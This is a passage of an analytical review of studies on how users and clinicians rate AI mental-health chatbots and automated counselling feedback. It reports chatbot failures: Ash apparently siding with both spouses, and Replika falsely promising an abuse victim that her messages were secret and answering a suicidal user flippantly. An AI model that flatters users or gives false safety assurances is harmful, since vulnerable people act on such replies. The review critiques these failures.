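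Agreement on goals also means less when the AI agrees with everyone. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of people who use the well-being app Ash, quotes a user who had consulted Ash about the same issue as their husband and concluded that "AI always sides with the person using the app". Both spouses could report an excellent alliance with Ash while it encouraged each of them to blame the other.

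The questionnaire may also partly measure a general liking for the chatbot rather than alliance with it. Among Spring Health's users, alliance correlated at 0.81 with ratings of how acceptable the chatbot was, so the two scores shared about two thirds of their variation (0.81² = 0.66). The evidence that the questionnaire works comes largely from human therapy. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* supports its use of the short form by citing high internal consistency and correlations above 0.64 with another alliance questionnaire, across psychotherapy settings. Those results can't establish that the items mean the same thing when people rate a chatbot. Graupensperger and colleagues also caution that alliance may work differently with a chatbot, which lacks a therapist's social standing.

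A high score may partly reflect how much a person needs company. Clare's users, especially lonely ones, reported a strong bond within three to five days, and those with a stronger alliance tended to have more symptoms. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed people using a version of the inventory for digital tools and found that those with higher alliance scores used chatbots more often (a correlation of 0.36 among 73 people). A good working relationship would produce that correlation, but so would loneliness, by making people use a chatbot more and feel closer to it.

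The measure is most useful for comparing one chatbot with another, or with a workbook, among similar users. The goal and task scores deserve more weight than the bond score. Comparing a chatbot's 3.6 with a human therapist's 3.6 is much less reliable, because clients may expect less of a chatbot. A client might give a chatbot that remembers her name the same score as a therapist who remembers her divorce.

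### Who gives the highest ratings?

Stamatis and colleagues studied which users found Ash most helpful. Two of the four researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and helped fund a third researcher's work. The team emailed known Ash users and received 1,261 completed surveys. Their analysis covers the 395 people who also wrote something about therapy that could be coded. Two coders noted whether each person mentioned shame or stigma, difficulty getting a therapist, or cost.

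The 395 users rated Ash's helpfulness 3.95 out of 5 on average. After adjustment for age, gender, comfort with discussing mental health and the other barriers, people who mentioned shame rated it 0.45 points higher than those who did not, and people who mentioned access problems rated it 0.31 points higher. People who mentioned cost did not rate it significantly differently. Many users' comments fit these results. One man was embarrassed because "guys should have it together", and others described therapists with full calendars.

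People rated whether Ash *could* help with their mental health, so a high rating may reflect hope as well as experience. The differences are also modest. Shame accounted for only 3.3% of the variation in ratings, and many people who mentioned no barrier liked the app.

The link with shame appeared only among people who had already seen a mental-health professional. In that group, those who mentioned shame rated Ash 4.46 on average, compared with 3.82 for the rest. Among people who had never seen a professional, the average was 3.96 either way. Stamatis and colleagues suggest that people can start therapy and still find it hard to face another person's judgment, which makes a chatbot attractive.

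That may be right, but the survey asked the two groups different questions. It asked people who had never had therapy why they hadn't, and invited those with therapy experience to share any other thoughts about their experience with professionals. Someone in the second group who mentioned fear of judgment may have been remembering a therapist who made her feel judged, and her high rating for Ash could come from that bad experience rather than from shame in general. The difference between the groups is also imprecise, because only 46 people with therapy experience and 25 without it mentioned shame.

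People who used Ash more did not always rate it higher. Those who mentioned cost had 70% more sessions than those who did not, but found it no more helpful. People who mentioned access problems had 64% more sessions. Those who mentioned shame gave higher ratings but had no more sessions. Ash was free during the study, so people who could not afford a therapist may have used it often because they had few alternatives. A company that judged its app by session counts could therefore overestimate how much these users liked it.

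Other studies offer limited evidence about who rates chatbots highly, not enough to predict who will like a given one. Men reported a slightly stronger bond with Clare than women did (3.9 against 3.7), while an earlier study of Woebot found the reverse. Among Spring Health's users, Black participants reported a stronger alliance than white participants, but only 19 Black participants were included. Household income was unrelated to usability, acceptability or alliance.

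### Opinions from people who may never have tried it

Many surveys about AI mental-health support don't require participants to have used any. Katsiroumpa, Konstantakopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale*, wrote a questionnaire, the AIMHS, to measure attitudes towards mental-health chatbots. They tested it on 428 adults in Greece who spent at least half an hour a day on chatbots, social media or websites, so people who used only social media and had never used a chatbot could take part.

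Two of its five items compare chatbots with human therapists, on empathy and on problem-solving. The other three are about whether chatbots can expand access to care by reducing geographic barriers, reducing financial barriers and being available around the clock. People answer each item from 1 to 5, and the score is the average after reversing the negatively worded empathy item.

Someone who strongly agrees with all three statements about access but thinks chatbots are far worse than therapists at both empathy and problem-solving would score (5 + 5 + 5 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 3.4, on the favourable side of neutral. That score may reflect only that chatbots are cheap and always available. The researchers also tested an item about whether chatbots give correct information on mental health, but dropped it after the factor analysis. AIMHS scores correlated at 0.45 with the Short Trust in Automation Scale,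 so people who trust AI tend to have better opinions of mental-health chatbots, but the two questionnaires are far from interchangeable.

*A Study on the Factors Associated with College Students' Intention to Use* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 375 students in China over four days in April 2026. Students who thought AI was more empathetic trusted it more, and those who trusted it more were more willing to use it for their mental health. Students who worried about privacy trusted it less and were less willing to use it.

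The questionnaire did not name a product or show a sample conversation. Its items referred to generative AI, AI psychological counselling tools and AI-based mental health services, so students may have had different things in mind from one item to the next. A student could agree that AI understands her feelings because of what a friend had told her, or because of her experience using ChatGPT for homework. Fan and colleagues therefore treat the answers as intentions to use a broadly defined or hypothetical service, rather than as acceptance based on experience.

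Such surveys can show a university why students might avoid a new service. If students are worried about privacy, for instance, the university can explain who will see their conversations. But students who say AI would understand them are predicting, while Spring Health users who mark "neutral" for feeling understood are rating conversations they have had. Averaging the two kinds of answer, or citing one as evidence for the other, would hide any disappointment that comes with use.

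### Does trust change with use?

In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) could test whether experience changes people's minds, because they asked the same people before and after and compared them with people who did not use the system. They randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to six weeks with either an app, Limbic Care, or a digital workbook containing the same course of exercises. The research came from Limbic, the company that makes the app.

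Participants rated their trust in well-being apps that use AI at the start and in the final week. Trust rose only in the app group, and the estimated difference between the app and workbook groups' changes was 0.41 points. The paper reports this as −0.408 (workbook compared with app), with a 95% confidence interval of −0.590 to 0.226 and a p-value below 0.001. That p-value is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero. The upper limit is probably missing a minus sign, since −0.408 is exactly halfway between −0.590 and −0.226.

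Participants also said whether they would prefer a well-being course as an app with an AI chatbot or as a workbook. By the final week, preference for the app had grown in both groups, with no significant difference between them, even though one group had used only the workbook. Without that group, the researchers might have concluded that using Limbic Care increased people's preference for apps. For trust, however, the comparison supports the conclusion that the app itself had an effect.

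Trust grew even though the average person in the app group spent only about an hour in Limbic Care over the six weeks and opened it only once in the final week. The app group rated it easier to use than the workbook group rated the workbook (d = 0.40) and more personalized (d = 0.56), but no more satisfying or useful. People can apparently come to trust an app more without finding it more helpful than a set of worksheets. Participants knew which product they had received, so some may have reported more trust because they thought the researchers hoped for it.

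The question about trust covered AI well-being apps in general, so the answers don't show whether people came to trust Limbic Care itself. Limbic Care checks what its language model writes and directs people in crisis to other help. A user who comes to trust AI apps in general after a good experience with it may also trust an app without such checks.

Unlike Limbic's users, Spring Health's users did not come to view chatbots more favorably. Their average score on a questionnaire about attitudes to mental-health chatbots was 49.4 before they used one and 48.5 two weeks later, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They typically spent more than two hours with their chatbot, longer than Limbic's users spent with theirs. It is hard to say why the results differ, because the two studies asked different questions and Spring Health had no comparison group. One plausible reason is that Spring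 Health was testing an early prototype, and many of its users spent part of those two hours answering the same questions again.

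## How do clinicians rate AI counselling?

Clinicians have rated chatbots poorly after testing them on difficult cases, but have rated AI's written advice at least as highly as an expert's when they didn't know who wrote it. About half of one small group of clinicians would recommend a chatbot to a client, and many of them said it would depend on the client. Clinicians' views on the general idea of an AI therapist differ surprisingly little from those of patients and the public.

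### Playing the client

Moylan and Doherty (2025), in *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, had eight mental-health professionals talk to the chatbots Wysa and Replika in summer 2023. Their makers present Wysa as a mental-health chatbot and Replika as a companion, though Replika also offers help with panic attacks and crises.

The eight had 1.9 years of professional experience on average. They were trainee psychotherapists, assistant psychologists, crisis-line volunteers, a social worker and a social care worker. Each played a client of the kind they met at work, usually for 10 to 15 minutes per chatbot. One pretended to be a survivor of child sexual abuse with suicidal thoughts, another to be living with domestic violence, and another to be homeless. They then filled in a trust questionnaire about each chatbot and gave a long interview.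 Seven completed both questionnaires:

| Chatbot | Average trust | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wysa | 42.7 | 9.8 | 32 | 58 |
| Replika | 38.9 | 16.7 | 25 | 73 |

Moylan and Doherty do not explain in their methods how they scored the questionnaire. They call it the Trust in Automation scale and cite Gutzwiller and colleagues' criticism of the Jian scale, so they probably used the twelve-item Jian scale. The range of scores suggests that they reversed the distrust items. If they had not, anyone whose trust and distrust answers were exact opposites would score between 42 and 54, and only someone who found Replika both highly trustworthy and rather deceptive could score 73. With reversed scoring, 48 is neutral, so both averages show mild distrust.

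The scale, described as covering competence, reliability and predictability, could also be Körber's nineteen-item questionnaire. If those items were scored from 1 to 5, a neutral total would be 57 and the averages would show stronger distrust.

The researchers found no significant difference between the two chatbots (t = 0.76 in size, P = .48). The t value is the average difference divided by its standard error, which is roughly how much that average would vary by chance between samples. The difference was 42.7 − 38.9 = 3.8 points, so the standard error was 3.8 / 0.76 = 5 points. With only seven people, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.45 standard errors either side:

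3.8 ± 2.45 × 5 = −8.4 to 16.0.

The data are therefore compatible with Wysa being ahead by 16 points or behind by 8. On the Jian scale, only 12 points separate a neutral rater from the patient in the earlier example who mildly trusted her software. Seven people were too few to detect anything but a large difference, so the result doesn't show that professionals trusted the two chatbots equally.

One person's unusual rating of 73 also raised Replika's average substantially. Without that person, the average would have been about 33. The same person gave Wysa at most 58, so Wysa must have led by at least 7 points on average among the other six. The averages therefore make opinions of Replika look less negative than most of them were, though this is no reason to discard the rating.

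In the interviews, participants described several failures. When the social worker told Wysa she was being abused, it offered her a grounding exercise, a technique for calming down by focusing on the present. Replika assured her that nobody would ever find out about their messages, although abusers often search their victims' phones. It also suggested sending selfies. When a crisis-line volunteer told Replika he was suicidal, it replied "you are important XOXO". Both chatbots eventually recognised crises, but only after participants stated the danger explicitly. On the positive side, one participant praised Wysa for declining to give a diagnosis, and another found Replika more human-like.

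A trust score summarises such failures poorly. An average 5 points below neutral looks like mild doubt, but a woman who believes her messages are safe could be hurt if her partner finds them. The score also doesn't show that the two chatbots worried people for different reasons. Many participants thought Wysa's impersonal replies made emotional dependence unlikely, but some feared Replika's human-like manner would encourage it.

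Neither chatbot is a good guide to current ones. Moylan and Doherty describe Replika as using GPT-2 and a version of GPT-3, and language models have improved a lot since then. The scenarios are more useful today than the scores, because a developer could still use them to test a new chatbot.

### Advice rated blind

For Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed Swedish clinicians, nearly all of them psychologists, rated answers to readers' letters in a newspaper advice column. Mental-health experts had written the published answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 twenty other columns to draw on, had it answer six letters, and removed signs of AI writing such as bullet points. Each clinician read both answers to at least two letters, rated them from 1 to 5, and guessed who had written them. The averages were:

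| Quality | AI wrote it | Expert wrote it | Clinician guessed AI | Clinician guessed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.67 | 3.39 | 2.91 | 4.19 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.66 | 3.27 | 2.83 | 4.13 |

GPT-4's answers scored slightly higher on every measure, but only the differences in emotional and motivational empathy were statistically significant. The researchers had planned for at least 64 clinicians, so they could easily have missed a small difference in scientific quality. One columnist wrote four of the six expert answers, so the study largely compares GPT-4 with one person's writing.

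The clinicians guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. But raters skilled in therapy reliably recognised AI in the simulated sessions described earlier, so an edited letter may be easier to mistake for human work than a whole conversation.

Clinicians gave much higher ratings to responses they believed an expert had written, by 0.82 points on scientific quality and 1.70 on emotional empathy. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards experts. But as with Hatch and colleagues' readers, the ratings may have influenced the guesses about who wrote each response. A bias the size of Festor and colleagues' label effect (0.33 points) would explain about a fifth of the 1.70-point gap in emotional empathy. Clinicians may be more biased than Festor and colleagues' lay readers, but the Swedish data can't show by how much.

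These ratings are good evidence that GPT-4 could write an advice column that clinicians respected. They don't contradict the harsh verdicts on Wysa and Replika, because the task was much easier. A reader's letter (median length 340 words) sets out the whole problem at once, and the columnist never has to notice halfway through a conversation that someone is in danger.

### Would they recommend a chatbot?

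In *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots in Mental Health* (2025), 23 Australian practitioners rated how likely they were to recommend a chatbot to a client, from 1 (highly unlikely) to 4 (highly likely), before and after watching an 11-minute video. In the video, a fictional client used a chatbot built on GPT-4o for counselling and other tasks, and the client's therapist used it to write case notes and plan sessions.

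The average rating rose from 2.09 to 2.64. After the video, 12 of the 22 who gave a rating were likely to recommend a chatbot. According to the abstract, 19 of the 23 became more willing, but according to the main text only ten did. Ten is more plausible, because an average rise of 0.55 among 22 people is a total of 12 points, which is roughly what we would see if ten people each moved up by about a point.

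The video may have changed some minds, but the study had no comparison group. The interviewers had also made the video, and participants who knew this may have wanted to be polite.

Four of the ten who became more willing to recommend a chatbot also became more worried about safety. One participant was "spooked" by its response to suicidal thoughts. Another objected that it gave the client a crisis line's phone number instead of putting him through. Willingness and worry can rise together because a practitioner who has seen a chatbot work can have a clearer idea of whom it might help and whom it might endanger. Participants were more inclined to recommend a chatbot for stress or poor sleep than for trauma or suicidal intent. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) found in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* that Danish clinicians similarly limited their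 trust in an AI screening tool to low-risk uses.

The Australians also each picked the three most useful functions of chatbots from a list of eleven. Fifteen of the 23 (65%) chose writing case notes, compared with the 27% expected if they had picked at random. Finding relevant literature came second, but its share was not clearly above chance. Note-taking also ranked first among psychiatrists' uses of AI in practice, at 26%, in the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), which covered more than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada.

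When a survey reports that clinicians find AI useful, it matters whether they mean for paperwork or for counselling. A therapist can check an AI-drafted case note against her own memory of the session, but she can't supervise a client's conversations with a chatbot between sessions.

### Clinicians, patients and the public

Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn (2026), in *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?*, put the same questions to 658 people who worked or had worked in mental health, 451 patients who were in therapy or waiting for it, and 520 Americans chosen to match the census. They all read a description of an AI therapy chatbot and answered items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

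| Rating of AI chatbots | Clinicians | Patients | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall acceptance | 2.86 | 2.89 | 2.98 |
| Ease of use | 3.11 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| Convenience | 3.50 | 3.82 | 3.77 |
| Expected quality of therapy | 2.45 | 2.43 | 2.57 |
| Human connection | 2.06 | 2.00 | 2.17 |

Clinicians were only 0.12 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) less accepting of AI therapists than the public, and were almost level with patients. Which group someone belonged to accounted for 0.4% of the variation in acceptance, while a positive attitude to AI in general accounted for about 19% (a correlation of 0.44).

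Clinicians gave clearly lower ratings for ease of use and convenience, but not for quality or human connection, where one might expect their training to matter most. Patients were just as doubtful about quality and human connection. All three groups rated human connection lowest, even though, according to the description, using the chatbot was like texting a human therapist for most people.

The clinicians rated the idea of AI counselling rather than real conversations. A year's experience in the field was enough to count as a clinician, so a sample made up entirely of senior psychotherapists might have answered differently.

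Focus groups help explain such ratings. Cecil, Schaffernak and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the complexity of AI adoption in psychotherapy*, held separate discussions with 19 German therapists, 17 of them still in training, and 13 patients with depression or anxiety. They counted the remarks on each theme. The therapists made 13 remarks in total about the lack of human contact, as did the patients, so patients raised it more often per person. One patient said they would miss "the living counterpart".

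Therapists and patients differed most on avoidance. Therapists made eleven remarks about AI encouraging patients to avoid difficult people or situations, and patients made one. For example, someone with social anxiety might talk to a chatbot instead of risking a conversation with a colleague. One patient, by contrast, said they would welcome a button to press during a panic attack. The button could help, but a therapist might worry that the patient would never learn that the panic passes without it.

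A few talkative people can produce many remarks, so these counts don't measure how common each opinion is. Cecil and colleagues also told participants beforehand that AI could not fully replace the human side of therapy, which may have encouraged comments about human contact.

### What clinicians report from their own practice

*Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists about clients who use AI for support. Seven in ten were somewhat or very concerned. The lack of clinical oversight concerned 88%, inaccurate information 87%, and clients becoming overly reliant on the technology 80%, while 76% said AI was harming clients' wellbeing.

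More practitioners worried about oversight (88%) than were concerned at all (70%), which is odd. Perhaps only the concerned practitioners answered the detailed questions, in which case the 88% would be about 62% of the whole sample. The 80% is also ambiguous, since "overly reliant" could mean over-reliance on advice, emotional dependence or both.

A larger survey, by the American Psychological Association in April 2026, covered 1,242 US psychologists. EMARKETER's *Three-quarters of psychologists say patients discuss AI during therapy sessions* reports that 97% thought chatbots may reinforce harmful behaviour or delusional beliefs. Far fewer, 15%, had patients with distorted thinking or delusions linked to chatbots, according to the medical information service epocrates. In the same survey, 36% reported patients who became dependent on a chatbot, and 41% reported patients who used one to reinforce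 healthy coping skills.

These are percentages of psychologists, not of patients. Suppose that each psychologist had ten patients who used chatbots, and that 1.6% of such patients developed delusions. The share of psychologists with at least one case would then be

1 − 0.984¹⁰ = 0.15, or 15%.

A harm that affects few patients can still be familiar to many psychologists. The survey can't show the true rate, partly because only 6.3% of the psychologists invited took part, and those with a worrying case may have been more willing to respond. Clinicians also see few of the people who felt better after talking to a chatbot, for example about exam nerves, and never looked for a therapist.

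### Whose ratings are the better guide?

Clinicians and users disagree partly because they rate different conversations. Moylan and Doherty's participants pretended to be suicidal or abused. Spring Health excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts from its study, so its users' ratings provide little evidence of how the chatbot would handle a crisis.

Clinicians also notice what a chatbot leaves out. A therapist reading the transcript of the man who stayed off trains would see that the chatbot never suggested that he gradually start riding them again. This is the best reason to prefer clinicians' ratings to users' on whether advice is sound, especially when it involves dangers that users are unlikely to recognise, such as the false promise of secrecy.

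However, Moylan and Doherty acknowledge that fear of being replaced may have influenced their participants. One of the Australians compared recommending a chatbot to recommending an unapproved treatment, for which practitioners could be liable. Fear of replacement or liability could make clinicians too harsh, but their concerns may still be right. Patients' jobs aren't at stake, yet one of the German patients also feared that health services would use AI as a cheap alternative and cut therapy.

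Clinicians who are more familiar with AI may also view it more favourably. According to PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*, 79% of the American psychologists who used AI at work at least monthly thought it would probably make professionals more effective. As with trust in KFF's poll, it is unclear whether using AI made them optimistic or they used it because they were already optimistic.

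Role-play also has limits, because a professional acting lonely for fifteen minutes can't find out whether a chatbot comforts someone who really is lonely, or whether that person will still want to use it after a month. Users can better judge whether they felt understood and whether the conversation was tiresome.

Clinicians' ratings deserve the most weight when clinicians assess specific replies without knowing who wrote them and explain their low marks. Their general opinions of AI therapy deserve much less weight because they depend heavily on clinicians' views of AI as a whole.

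Even a sound clinical judgment of a chatbot depends on what the clinician compares it with. In a survey for the British charity Mind, 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health used them instead of formal support. Of these, 18% could not get formal support, so a safe chatbot might be better than nothing for them, even if it is worse than a therapist. But 31% preferred AI. If they could have seen a therapist, they may be missing better help, and a clinician is right to compare the chatbot with a therapist.

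## How do counsellors rate automated feedback on their own work?

Counsellors generally find automated feedback easy to use, and most who have tried it say they would use it again. But these ratings come from small studies, mostly after practice conversations in which an actor, a student or an AI played the client. Counsellors are concerned about errors, how well a score reflects their skill, and who else will see it. Clients have concerns too, and a counsellor can't get feedback on a session if the client doesn't want software to analyse it.

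### From a recording to a score

Much of this software began with motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change, because researchers already had a detailed way of scoring it by hand. Trained coders listen to a recording and label everything the counsellor says. Learning to do this takes about three months, and coding a 20-minute session can take two hours, so most sessions are never scored.

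*Automated evaluation of psychotherapy skills using speech and language technologies* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) describes software that carries out the whole evaluation from a session recording. The software finds the speech, separates it by speaker, transcribes it and identifies which speaker is the therapist. It then splits the transcript into utterances, each expressing roughly one thought, and gives each of the therapist's utterances one of 19 labels, or none if the meaning is unclear.

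If a client says that the court sent him, the reply "That's why you're here" is a simple reflection because it repeats what he said. "This wasn't your choice to be here" is a complex reflection because it adds something he only implied. "Tell me about your family" counts as an open question even though it is phrased as a command, and "How often did you go to that bar?" is a closed question.

The scores come from counting these labels. If a trainee makes 12 reflections and asks 16 questions, her reflection-to-question ratio is 12 / 16 = 0.75. If the software mistakes four of her reflections for questions, the ratio drops to 8 / 20 = 0.40, because each mistake removes a reflection and adds a question. The software could make such mistakes because it assigns labels from the transcript alone, and a sentence like "You've been drinking more since the move" can be a reflection or a question depending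 on the speaker's tone.

The software also rates the whole session from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy. The therapist gets a web page with her scores, her share of the talking time and a transcript linked to the audio, so she can check any label she doubts. If the recording is too noisy or the two voices are too similar, she gets an error message instead, which is sensible because the software could otherwise score the client's words as hers.

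Some tools give feedback during the conversation. *ReadMI* describes an app that counts questions and reflections and sets off a buzzer and a light when a trainee asks three closed questions in a row. Newer tools use language models to explain what was weak about a reply and suggest a better one.

### CORE-MI and the authority of a score

CORE-MI (Counselor Observer Ratings Expert for Motivational Interviewing) was an early automated feedback system. Ten novice and eleven experienced counsellors each held a ten-minute session with an actor playing a client, then read the software's report. According to *Design feasibility of an automated, machine-learning based feedback system for motivational interviewing* (2019), all of them found the system easy to use and were satisfied with their feedback. The report matched how 83% of them saw their own performance, and 90% said they were likely to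 use such feedback in their practice.

With 21 counsellors, 90% means 19, and the 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 99%. The 83% can't be a share of all 21, since 17 would be 81% and 18 would be 86%, so a few counsellors probably skipped that question. Agreement with the scores is also weak evidence that they were right. A counsellor who wrongly believes she listens well would disagree with an accurate report, and flattering scores would match many people's opinion of themselves.

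*It's hard to argue with a computer* (Hirsch, Soma and Merced, 2018) describes interviews with the 21 counsellors. The reports prompted 18 to reflect on how they used the techniques and seven to talk about what they could improve. Some had trouble understanding what the measures meant. Novices seemed willing to accept the evaluation because it looked objective, while experienced counsellors were more likely to question scores that didn't match their own impressions.

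The novices' deference is worrying because the scores are less objective than they look. The developers trained the software on 1,825 sessions, 356 of which human coders had labelled in detail, according to Atkins in *Automated reporting on therapist's fidelity to motivational interviewing*. *Should We Trust our Judgments about the Proficiency of Motivational Interviewing Counselors* (2014) notes that agreement between human coders ranges from fair in some studies to excellent in others. Software has the advantage of applying the same rules to everyone, but if its human coders undervalued a certain way of showing empathy, it will probably learn to do the same.

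The experienced counsellors who objected may have noticed real errors, or they may have disliked a low score. To settle a particular dispute, an independent expert would have to code the same session without knowing the software's score or the counsellor's opinion.

All 21 counsellors thought CORE-MI could be used for feedback and supervision, but four worried that workplaces would misuse it. *It's Hard To Argue With A Computer* also discusses perceptions of surveillance. A trainee might welcome a low empathy score that only she and her supervisor see, but dread having the same score in her personnel file. If her clinic set a target for the ratio of reflections to questions, she could meet it by repeating what her clients said.

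These concerns are no longer hypothetical, because a service called Lyssn produces CORE-MI scores from uploaded sessions for a monthly fee per counsellor, according to a review of training technology, *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health* (Magill, Mastroleo and Martino, 2022). We can infer little from the favourable ratings of CORE-MI about how counsellors would feel if their employer paid that fee, because the people who gave those ratings had a session with an actor and their jobs didn't depend on the result.

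People who had only seen such a tool described were less enthusiastic. Kleine, Kokje and colleagues (2023), in *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools*, showed 206 psychology students and trainee therapists slides about a tool modelled on CORE-MI. On five-point scales, they gave it 3.7 for ease of use, 3.4 for trust and 3.2 for usefulness, but 2.9 for their intention to use it. It is hard to say how much trying the tool would have changed their minds, because CORE-MI's testers may have been unusually interested in the technology to begin with.

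Kleine and colleagues found that trainees who trusted the tool less were also much less inclined to use it, with a correlation of 0.66 between trust and intention to use. Trust was unrelated to intention only after the researchers adjusted for the other ratings, especially usefulness, which correlated with trust at 0.68. So once we know how useful trainees think the tool is, knowing how much they trust it helps little in predicting whether they intend to use it.

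Trainees' intention to use the tool also depended on social influence, meaning whether they thought people important to them would want them to use it. Social influence remained a clear predictor after adjustment. A trainee may therefore say she intends to use automated feedback partly because she expects her supervisor or future employer to approve.

### Nine therapists over ten weeks

CORE-MI's testers used it for one short session. Malins, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, followed nine therapists who invited their real clients to take part over ten weeks. Their software used what was said in a session to predict how well the client was likely to do. The therapists combined these predictions with deliberate practice, which means identifying a weak skill and rehearsing it repeatedly with corrective feedback.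 The whole programme took 32 hours.

The therapists' ratings of the programme's acceptability rose by 2.25 standard deviations, and their ratings of its credibility rose by 1.11. Their ratings of its feasibility rose by 0.67, which could be due to chance. Their therapeutic skills also improved, by 2.57 standard deviations.

These effects are well above 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect, but they may partly reflect a small standard deviation, which can occur when nine people give similar answers. If their acceptability ratings had a standard deviation of 0.4 on a five-point scale, a rise of 0.9 points would produce an effect of 2.25.

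The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. Therapists who spend 32 hours on a programme may come to like it because they enjoyed the practice, got to know the researchers, or wanted the time to have been worthwhile. The first ratings were also predictions, while the later ones drew on experience. The Limbic Care trial included a workbook group to guard against these effects. The right comparison for Malins's therapists would be a group that did the same deliberate practice without the automated feedback.

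That comparison is especially important because few clients agreed to have their sessions analysed, which Malins and colleagues attribute to concerns about AI and a lack of trust in the system. The therapists must therefore have received fewer automated reports than planned. This makes it more likely that the practice, rather than the software, explains much of the improvement in their ratings and skills.

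Low uptake could also distort the feedback. Clients who trust their therapist are probably more willing to be recorded than clients who are thinking of leaving. If so, therapists would get reports mainly on relationships that were already going well, and few on the clients they most needed help with.

Malins and colleagues also compared 97 clients whom the therapists saw in the ten weeks before the programme with 79 they saw during it. The share who reliably improved rose from 58% to 61% for depression and from 65% to 75% for anxiety, but neither change was statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in anxiety runs from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 23.

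### CARE: four ways to review a practice session

Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) did include a comparison in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*. They gave 25 doctoral students on a psychotherapy course a tool called CARE, in which students talk aloud with patients played by an AI. One patient has suicidal thoughts but plays them down, and another is in love with the therapist.

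After a conversation, a second AI can comment on the student's replies. It marks strengths and weaknesses in eight skills, including empathy, reflections and questions. It also explains its judgment and suggests an alternative reply. The researchers wanted to know whether this feedback was useful, and whether students should reflect on the whole session or on individual lines. In the line-by-line version with AI feedback, a student compares her reply with the AI's suggestion, considers how the patient would have reacted to each, and writes what she would say now.

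An ordinary trial would have split the 25 students into four groups of about six, and a few generous raters in one group could have decided the result. In a micro-randomized trial, the software chooses again at every opportunity. Each time a student finished a practice, CARE randomly picked one of four review activities, so the same student could try several of them. The typical student got seven such draws over five weeks. The estimated ratings were:

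| Review activity | Rating out of 7 | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole session, no AI feedback | 4.61 | Baseline |
| Whole session, AI feedback | 4.66 | +0.05 (−0.91 to 1.02) |
| Line by line, no AI feedback | 4.06 | −0.55 (−2.18 to 1.08) |
| Line by line, AI feedback | 5.90 | +1.29 (0.29 to 2.29) |

Neither AI feedback nor line-by-line reflection had a detectable benefit on its own. If their effects added up, the combination would have scored 4.61 + 0.05 − 0.55 = 4.11, but it scored 5.90. One plausible reason is that students who reflected on single lines without AI feedback often didn't know why the software had picked those lines, which ten of the 15 who remembered the activity complained about. With AI feedback, students at least had another reply to compare with their own.

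The rating averages two items, one on whether the practice session was valuable for the student's development as a therapist and one on whether the student gained useful insights from it. Both items cover the whole session, including the conversation with the AI patient, so the 5.90 isn't a rating of the AI feedback alone. Students were randomly assigned to a review activity, so that activity can still explain the 1.29-point difference.

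Students practised 171 times but rated only 91 of these practices. If bored students tended to close the program before rating it, the averages are too high. The comparison between activities would also be biased if some bored more students than others. A software fault also hid the reflection questions in 48% of the cases where students should have reflected on the whole session, including those in the baseline. Louie and colleagues left these cases out of the main analysis. When they included them, the combined activity had an advantage of 1.00 points (0.32 to 1.67), so the result doesn't depend on excluding them.

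Students completed the reflection they were offered in only 16 of 88 sessions with line-by-line questions and one of 48 with questions about the whole session. Most of the 91 ratings must therefore have come from sessions without a completed reflection. Students may have valued reading the AI's alternative next to their own reply even when they wrote no reflection. If so, the layout could matter more than the writing exercise.

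### Did the students' skills improve?

Louie and colleagues also used software to score four skills in each student's next practice. After the highest-rated activity, students used fewer strong questions. The difference was 0.129 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.25), or about 13 percentage points if the measure is a share of the student's utterances. The activity may have made students worse, but there are several other possible explanations.

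The researchers suggest that students were thinking critically about the AI's advice and trying approaches that the software didn't measure. This is possible because the course was about building and repairing the relationship with a client, which takes more than good questions. Asking fewer questions can also be an improvement if a counsellor replaces them with reflections. But the estimate for strong reflections also fell, though that change could easily be due to chance.

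The measure is also rough. Pairs of experts agreed on whether an utterance contained a strong question only 73% of the time, even after seeing each other's labels and reasons. The software was correct about 78% of the time, but the researchers tested it on data they had also used to tune it, so it may do worse on new conversations.

Chance is another possible explanation. There were 12 comparisons, three for each of four skills. If none of the activities had an effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. The published figures for empathy and reflections are also identical to the last decimal place, which suggests a copying error, so the result for one of these skills is probably missing.

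Automated coaching can change how people talk, at least while they are receiving it. Magill and colleagues describe a trial of ClientBot in which 151 non-clinicians practised with a simulated client or got no training. Those who received coaching used more open questions and reflections during the coaching phase. To find out whether CARE's students got better or worse, experts would have to score their later sessions without knowing which review activity each student had done.

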